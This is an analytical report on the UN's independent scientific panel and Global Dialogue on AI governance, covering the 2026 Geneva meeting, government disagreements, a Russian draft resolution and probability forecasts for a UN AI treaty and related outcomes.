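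Accounts of the attendance differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

Either figure is high for a first meeting, but attendance is a poor measure of results. The IGF's 2023 meeting had more than twice as many participants. The number of ministers is more encouraging, because after 20 years the IGF's supporters were still hoping to attract more ministers.

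Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network to help countries build AI skills at the meeting, according to the United Nations. These are the Secretary-General's initiatives, and governments did not negotiate them at the Dialogue, so they don't count as its results on the outcome scale.

### What the co-chairs' summary contains

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

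- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity;
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation;
- everyone involved must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
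- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, which do not commit states to do anything. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes in Geneva, but the list has no separate point on the safety of the most advanced systems, the subject of the panel's strongest warnings.

The summary also has little formal standing. It records the co-chairs' own observations and is "not a negotiated outcome document", in the UN's words. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledged continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those differences cover most of what an agreement would have to settle.

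In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

### Where governments disagreed

EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements in Geneva and found them divided over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on international human rights law. The G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their statement, and neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes help with AI skills.

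Leaving a subject out of a short speech is weaker evidence of opposition than objecting to it. Japan does not oppose human rights law, and Uruguay had spoken for the G77 and China only months before. The omissions probably reflect what each speaker considered most urgent, which for many developing countries was access to the technology.

The article considers access the most promising subject for commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's development work. It also finds that the statements contained very little about which forum should deal with the dangers AI could pose to peace and security. The Dialogue can't fill all of this gap, because its mandate excludes military uses.

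Civil society groups wanted more attention to rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* welcomed the first meeting as a beginning and asked for the second to be more inclusive and rights-based.

### The American and Chinese positions

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and that July it adopted a China-sponsored one on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both passed without a vote, and resolution 79/325 refers to them.

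The United States changed course under President Trump, voting in 2025 against a resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported the year before. It warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 it also voted against the panel, a civilian body that only writes reports.

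China has moved towards the UN's position, or at least not away from it. It voted for the panel's members and speaks through the G77 and China group, which has called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair part in AI governance. But it is also building alternatives. In July 2025 it proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai.

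*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing by the American think tank Brookings, describes the US and China as further apart after the summer's meetings. China's support for UN discussions doesn't show that it would accept binding limits on its own AI companies, and no UN body has yet asked it to.

### The November vote on a Russian draft

AI had become a major subject at the UN by the autumn. In the General Assembly's yearly debate in September, 128 delegations raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More speakers mentioned AI than climate change.

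Russia then introduced a resolution to review the two bodies' first year and express support for them. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with well under half of the UN's members in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while two Russian reports give 42.

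The draft has 13 points and does not cover military uses, according to the Russian newspaper report *Зампостпреда при ООН* (Коммерсантъ, 2026). Its other sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and more help for developing countries. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems, which suggests that wording on human rights was not the main obstacle to agreement.

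Most recorded objections were about process. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, Russia was also accused of quoting the co-chairs' summary selectively and paying too much attention to open-source AI.

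Russia said it had removed the most disputed passages and had not meant to split the consensus. It claimed that its opponents objected to giving priority to developing countries and to expressing concern that a few companies and states control the technology. This is only Russia's account, and it doesn't explain why some developing countries withheld support. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the two bodies' existing mandates.

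The vote is a poor measure of support for the panel and Dialogue themselves, since many of the 57 opponents had voted for the panel's members in February. But it shows how easily governments can divide over a text that creates no obligations. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

### The New York session in 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Assembly's president appointed them on 16 October 2026, six and a half months before the meeting.

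They have a harder task than their predecessors, who could decide for themselves what to write. Governments have to accept a text of "common understandings", and some of them fought over the Russian draft. De Mooij suggests using the panel's work to guide the consultations. That would give governments a shared starting point on the evidence, but their November dispute was mostly about who gets to shape the process.

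If the consultations succeed, their result will feed into the review of the compact in September 2027. Governments could then give the Dialogue a stronger mandate, keep it as it is or end it.

### The two bodies on the five features

The table uses the same five features as the comparison of earlier cases.

| Feature | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to negotiate a treaty | No | No; consultations on "common understandings" in 2027 |
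| Major powers all accept binding rules | Not at issue | No |
| Decision rule | None in the resolution | None in the resolution; the yearly meeting takes no decisions |
| Members | 40 experts | All states, with other groups taking part |
| Existing treaty to feed | No UN treaty on AI; reports go to the Dialogue | No; results go to the 2027 review |

The panel most resembles the IPCC in its first years, except that no AI treaty is in prospect for its reports to inform. The Dialogue is closest to the IGF, but adds a planned round of talks among governments, which the IGF lacked for its first 20 years.

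### Score

The count starts with resolution 79/325, so the first grades are due in 2030.

| Body | Grade if scored in December 2026 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (2025) | Continuation only | | | |
| Global Dialogue (2025) | Continuation only | | | |

The panel would move up to "influential report" if a law or agreement drew on its findings. The Russian draft would not raise the Dialogue to "non-binding text", even if the Assembly adopts it, because Russia wrote it outside the Dialogue. A set of agreed common understandings in 2027 could be enough if it addresses how states should behave rather than only listing subjects for further discussion.

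## Forecasts for the AI panel and dialogue

The AI panel and the Dialogue will probably both still be meeting in 2030, and by then one of the panel's reports will probably have shaped a law or an agreement. The Dialogue has slightly less than an even chance of producing a text that governments negotiated. The chance of a UN treaty on AI by 2035 is about 8%.

| Question | Reference class | Starting rate | Estimate | Range |
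|---|---|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly opens treaty negotiations on AI by 2030 | Subjects whose first UN body could not negotiate | 8.5% | 8% | 4–15% |
| States adopt a UN treaty on AI by 2035 | Subjects studied by disarmament expert groups | 15% | 8% | 3–15% |
| Both bodies still meet in 2030 | UN committees | 84–91% | 82% | 70–90% |
| The Dialogue adopts a negotiated text by 2030 | Forums created only to talk | 40% | 45% | 30–60% |
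| A panel report shapes a law or agreement by 2030 | Large scientific assessments | 60% | 70% | 50–85% |

"By 2030" and "by 2035" mean by the end of that year. The estimates start from rates in past cases and are then adjusted for AI by judgement. Each range covers the values that someone who knows the record could reasonably defend. The two treaty questions exclude treaties that cover only weapons, because the panel and the Dialogue must not deal with military AI.

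### Treaty negotiations by 2030, worked in full

The test is whether, by 31 December 2030, the General Assembly adopts a resolution that sets up a conference or committee to negotiate a legally binding agreement on AI. The vote doesn't have to be unanimous.

Ten subjects in the record began with a body that had no power to negotiate: the arms trade, the high seas, cyber security, autonomous weapons, forests, migration, the internet, climate, biodiversity and agriculture. The Assembly opened treaty negotiations on two of them (20%), climate and the arms trade, within ten years of the first body's creation. It opened negotiations on the high seas about seven months after the ten-year mark. The rule of succession would raise the 20% to 25%, while the longer list of disarmament subjects gives 17% for a finished treaty, so 20% is a reasonable starting estimate for AI.

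That rate covers ten years, but only four remain until the end of 2030. The conversion has four steps:

1. The chance of no negotiations in ten years is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.
2. The chance of none in a single year is 0.80^(1/10) = 0.978.
3. The chance of none in four years is 0.978^4 = 0.915.
4. The chance of negotiations within four years is 1 − 0.915 = 0.085, or 8.5%.

In general, if the chance over ten years is *p*, the chance over *t* years is:

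1 − (1 − p)^(t/10)

Taking four tenths of 20% gives 8%, which is nearly the same. But this shortcut fails at higher probabilities. An 80% chance over ten years corresponds to 47% over four years, while four tenths of 80% is only 32%.

### Why the early years deserve a lower chance

The formula assumes the same chance every year, here about 2.2%. For treaties, this overstates the chance in the early years, because states usually have to agree on what the problem is before they negotiate and then need several more years to finish.

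The past cases are too few and too mixed to confirm a slow start. The high seas process took almost 19 years to reach a treaty, but states adopted the climate convention about three and a half years after creating the IPCC. The argument for a slow start therefore rests on the steps a treaty requires.

A decision to negotiate can come much sooner than a treaty. That decision took two years on climate and three on the arms trade. But in both cases the Assembly had already asked the first body to examine a possible treaty, and neither AI body has been asked to do that. About 6% is therefore a better estimate than 8.5% for the chance of such a decision in the next four years.

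Two facts raise it again. First, the Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote. It did so on cybercrime with 79 votes, the same number Russia's draft resolution on AI got in committee in November 2026. A similar coalition could start treaty talks on AI if it wanted to. Second, AI is developing faster than cybercrime did, and a serious accident could quickly change governments' positions.

It's less clear that this coalition wants a treaty. Russia's draft created no obligations, and many developing countries mainly want access to computing power and skills, which a treaty without the United States would do little to provide. An estimate of 8% leaves room for a surprise.

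The figure would be about 20% if treaties on autonomous weapons counted. The weapons convention's expert group has until late 2028 to recommend a protocol or a non-binding text, and if it fails, supporters could take a treaty to the Assembly. Separately, Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 set up informal exchanges on military AI in New York and Geneva, according to UNODA, with a factual summary going to the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States is unlikely to join any resulting ban. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 5% chance that it would sign one before 2031 (*Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*, 2021).

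### A UN treaty by 2035

The answer to this question is yes only if states adopt a binding agreement on AI in the General Assembly or at a conference it convened. The agreement doesn't have to be in force, and the major powers don't have to join it.

One starting rate comes from disarmament, where five of 34 subjects had a treaty within ten years of an expert report. The rule of succession gives a 17% chance over ten years, or 15% over the nine years that remain.

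The other way is to multiply the chance that talks open in time by the chance that they produce a treaty. Past negotiations took a median of 3.3 years, so talks would normally have to open by about the end of 2032. If the chance of talks opening is 20% per decade, the chance that they open by then is 12.5%. Counting the failed talks on cluster munitions and nuclear material, four of six negotiating mandates led to a treaty, so the rule of succession gives the next one a 62.5% chance. The combined chance is 8%.

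The second calculation is more useful because it takes into account that nobody has opened negotiations on AI yet. Some talks would run past 2035, while others might open later and finish quickly, as the climate convention talks did in 1.4 years. These two effects roughly cancel out, so the estimate stays at 8%. The estimate for opening negotiations by 2030 is the same only by coincidence, because the longer period makes talks more likely to start but some of them would fail.

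### Whether both bodies still meet in 2030

The answer is "yes" only if the panel publishes a report and the Dialogue holds a session in 2030, both with the Assembly's authority. If states merge either into another body, the answer is "no".

About one in five UN committees closes over ten years. At that rate, the AI panel and the dialogue each have a 91.5% chance of surviving the next four. The chance that both survive would be 84% if their fates were unrelated, and about 91.5% if they always survived or closed together. The second assumption is closer to the truth because one resolution created both and the General Assembly will review them together.

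That review, in the session that opens in September 2027, is the main danger. The resolution describes yearly meetings and sets no end date, but participants at a discussion Brookings hosted in July 2026 noted that the panel has a three-year remit and that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so the Assembly will also have to appoint new ones. Neither body has its own budget, and Guterres, who did most to promote them, leaves office at the end of 2026.

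On the other hand, states tend to renew UN bodies by default. They extended the Internet Governance Forum twice before making it permanent. Only two states voted against appointing the panel's members, and the United States can't veto a renewal in the General Assembly.

Forecasters are more pessimistic about a comparable body, the Global Partnership on AI. As of June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 33% chance of being active in 2031 (*Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*). Governments launched the partnership in 2020, and since 2024 it has worked as part of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Only 14 people made a forecast, so it deserves little weight, but a body can disappear into a larger one without anybody voting to abolish it. The Dialogue is more likely to end that way than to be abolished. The estimate for both the panel and the Dialogue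 is 82%.

### A negotiated text from the Dialogue

The test is the same as for a "non-binding text" on the outcome scale. The text must come from the Dialogue or the consultations its co-chairs lead.

Of the three forums created only to talk, the forest bodies had a text after five years, while the internet and migration forums did not. One success in three cases gives a starting rate of 40% under the rule of succession, with a 90% range of 10% to 75%. This rate depends heavily on the date chosen for the forest bodies, because counting from 2000 instead of 1995 removes the only success and lowers the rate to 20%.

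The Dialogue has one advantage over those forums, because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" in 2027. It therefore makes sense to estimate the steps separately:

- Governments agree on a text in 2027: 60%. They all have reasons to want some result, but 57 of them voted against the Russian draft.
- The text addresses conduct and doesn't merely list priorities: 60%. The first part of the test is easier to pass if the text says little.
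- If 2027 fails, a later session produces such a text by 2030: 15%.

The first two steps together give 36%. The third adds about 10 percentage points, for a total of roughly 45%.

A successful text would probably concentrate on helping poorer countries. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, while most other groups put safety first. Commitments on training and computing power would count as a success, but they would do little about the dangers the panel has warned of.

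### A report that shapes a law or agreement

This test requires written evidence because influence is easy to claim. By the end of 2030, a law or an agreement between governments must use a finding from the panel for a specific provision, or official papers must show that it did. A preamble that merely welcomes the panel's work does not count.

The IPCC and IPBES passed a similar test for an "influential report" within five years, and the agriculture assessment did not. With two successes in three cases, the rule of succession gives a probability of 60%. The 90% range is wide, from 25% to 90%, because there are only three cases.

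The AI panel has more chances than the earlier panels had to have a government use its findings. It should publish several yearly reports by 2030, while many governments are writing AI laws, and it needs only one of those governments to use one finding. The 2027 consultations also give the panel a user with a decision to make, which the agriculture assessment lacked.

But the panel's findings will be hard to trace. Governments can also cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers some of the same ground, or studies by their own institutes. According to Brookings, the panel's co-chairs have deliberately made no policy recommendations, so legislators have none to copy. The chance seems to be about 70%, but it would be well below half if the test also required evidence that the law would have been different without the panel.

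### What other forecasters expect

Metaculus has several questions about international AI rules. The table shows how the main forecasts have changed.

| Event | Earlier forecasts | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency oversees transformative AI, before 2030 | 50% (February 2025) | 47% |
| A new AI safety organisation includes at least three G7 countries, before 2029 | 46% (November 2025) | 49% |
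| The US and China sign an AI treaty, before 2030 | 35% (January 2025), 26% (August 2025) | 12% |
| The US and China sign an AI treaty, before 2035 | 59% (January 2025), 40% (August 2025) | 36% |

The 47% for an agency is much higher than the 8% for a UN treaty. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements. "Transformative" AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. If forecasters had in mind a body with real inspection powers, 47% before 2030 would be far too high. States would have to negotiate, adopt and ratify its founding treaty in about three years, and the median time just from a decision to negotiate to adoption is 3.3 years.

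The site's other forecasts suggest that many users expect something much weaker. In June 2026 they gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2030 to limit artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). An agency probably couldn't oversee the most advanced AI without those two countries. Opinions on the agency also differed widely in February 2025, when the 50% forecast came with a spread of 20% to 65%.

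The criteria for the safety organisation are easier to meet. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) requires a focus on AI safety and the participation of three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. It doesn't require a treaty or a link to the UN. A modest network of government institutes might count, so the 49% provides almost no information about the UN's two bodies.

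The closest match to a UN treaty is the question of whether the United States and China will both sign an AI regulation treaty before 2030. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave this a 35% chance in January 2025, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows 26% in August. The 12% forecast from June 2026 is listed under the shorter title "US-China AI Treaty" and is probably for the same question. A stricter version requires both countries to be parties to a treaty, which usually takes more than signing it. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 in July 2025 and fell to 16% a month later.

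Even this question differs from the UN one. Metaculus would count a bilateral deal, but not a UN treaty that the United States refused to sign. Informal promises would not count for either question. In 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement.

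The June 2026 figures fit the argument about early years. A chance of 12% before 2030 and 36% before 2035 is roughly 3.5% a year at first and 6% a year afterwards. But only 31 people had made a forecast, so the exact numbers mean little. On a similar question, listed on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance of a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

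Foreign policy experts also see a US-China agreement as a likelier route to binding AI rules than a process led by the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses to a survey in the spring of 2026. More than 80% of the experts expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, as Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer was a US-China agreement, though a UN-led process was also an option. The sample was far from global, since 84% of the respondents who gave a location were based in North America.

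### The objection that AI is different

These starting rates assume that AI will go roughly as earlier subjects did. There are two reasons to doubt this, one for raising the rates and one for lowering them.

The stakes could make a treaty on AI more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely. It argues that they are not on track to learn how in time, and that a halt is the only acceptable protection against AI taking control. A government that believed this would have a much stronger reason to negotiate than any had on forests or migration.

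The speed of AI could make a useful treaty less likely, because negotiators could easily finish rules for systems that nobody uses any more. The UN panel warned that the technology is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. According to the panel's figures, which Brookings summarises, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 50 and almost 1,000 times over a typical negotiation of 3.3 years.

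However, the record already includes subjects with extreme stakes. Eight of the 21 disarmament subjects that led to neither a treaty nor a text concerned nuclear weapons or technology. Governments knew nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people and still didn't agree. High stakes can even make agreement harder, because a state that expects a decisive advantage has more to lose by accepting limits.

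### How fast the ozone treaties were

The ozone treaties are the best evidence that states can move quickly. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Formal talks on limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in many fridges and spray cans, began in December 1986. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs, although scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

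The whole process was much slower. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the UN's environment programme set up a committee on the ozone layer in 1977. States adopted a first convention in March 1985, eight years after the committee was set up, but it contained no limits. The protocol took another two years. When the shock of 1985 came, governments had already been discussing the subject for years and had a convention to which they could attach a protocol.

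Including ozone among the bodies at least ten years old would raise the number with a treaty from two of 16 to three of 17, and the estimated rate only slightly, from 17% to 21%. The higher rate is too high, because ozone was chosen for its success.

A few countries hold most of the computing power for AI, much as a few chemical companies made most of the world's ozone-depleting CFCs. According to Brookings, which cites the panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Those two governments could therefore limit most of that capacity. But CFC producers could develop substitutes, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The United States also pushed for limits on CFCs but now opposes global rules on AI.

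A serious accident could change that. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping countries affected by one. Both were narrow, and neither limited nuclear power. In a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, participants estimated that an AI catastrophe would raise the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 from 10% to 30%. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

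In the CFR survey, more than 70% of experts said a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, conclude from this that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. That goes further than the survey, which asked what an accident would do if it happened.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an accident serious enough to change the major powers' positions in time for a UN treaty by 2035. If a treaty has a 20% chance after such an accident and a 5% chance without one, its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 8%. Raising the chance of an accident to 50% gives 12.5%, which is still within the range. The chance of a treaty after an accident is only 20% because frightened governments might well choose a faster forum than the UN.

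### Rules made outside the UN

A binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026), but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026, separate notice). That was still the case on 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member of the Council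 of Europe, so at least three members still have to ratify.

The convention's signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China or Russia. Each party can choose how to cover private companies, which makes the convention easier to join but less uniform. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while the European Union will rely on its own AI Act and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

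The Council of Europe's convention on AI could delay a UN treaty on AI or provoke one, because governments could repeat their dispute over its 2001 convention on cybercrime. Many Western governments later argued that the cybercrime convention made a UN treaty unnecessary. Russia and its supporters wanted a UN treaty partly because they had not shaped the existing convention.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are meanwhile building their own groups. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The United States also took part in the UN Dialogue in Geneva at working level, sending a White House adviser to speak.

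None of these groups would count towards the five forecasts, even if they wrote important rules. But a binding international treaty on AI will very likely be in force by 2030, because the Council of Europe's convention needs only four more ratifications, with four years left to get them.
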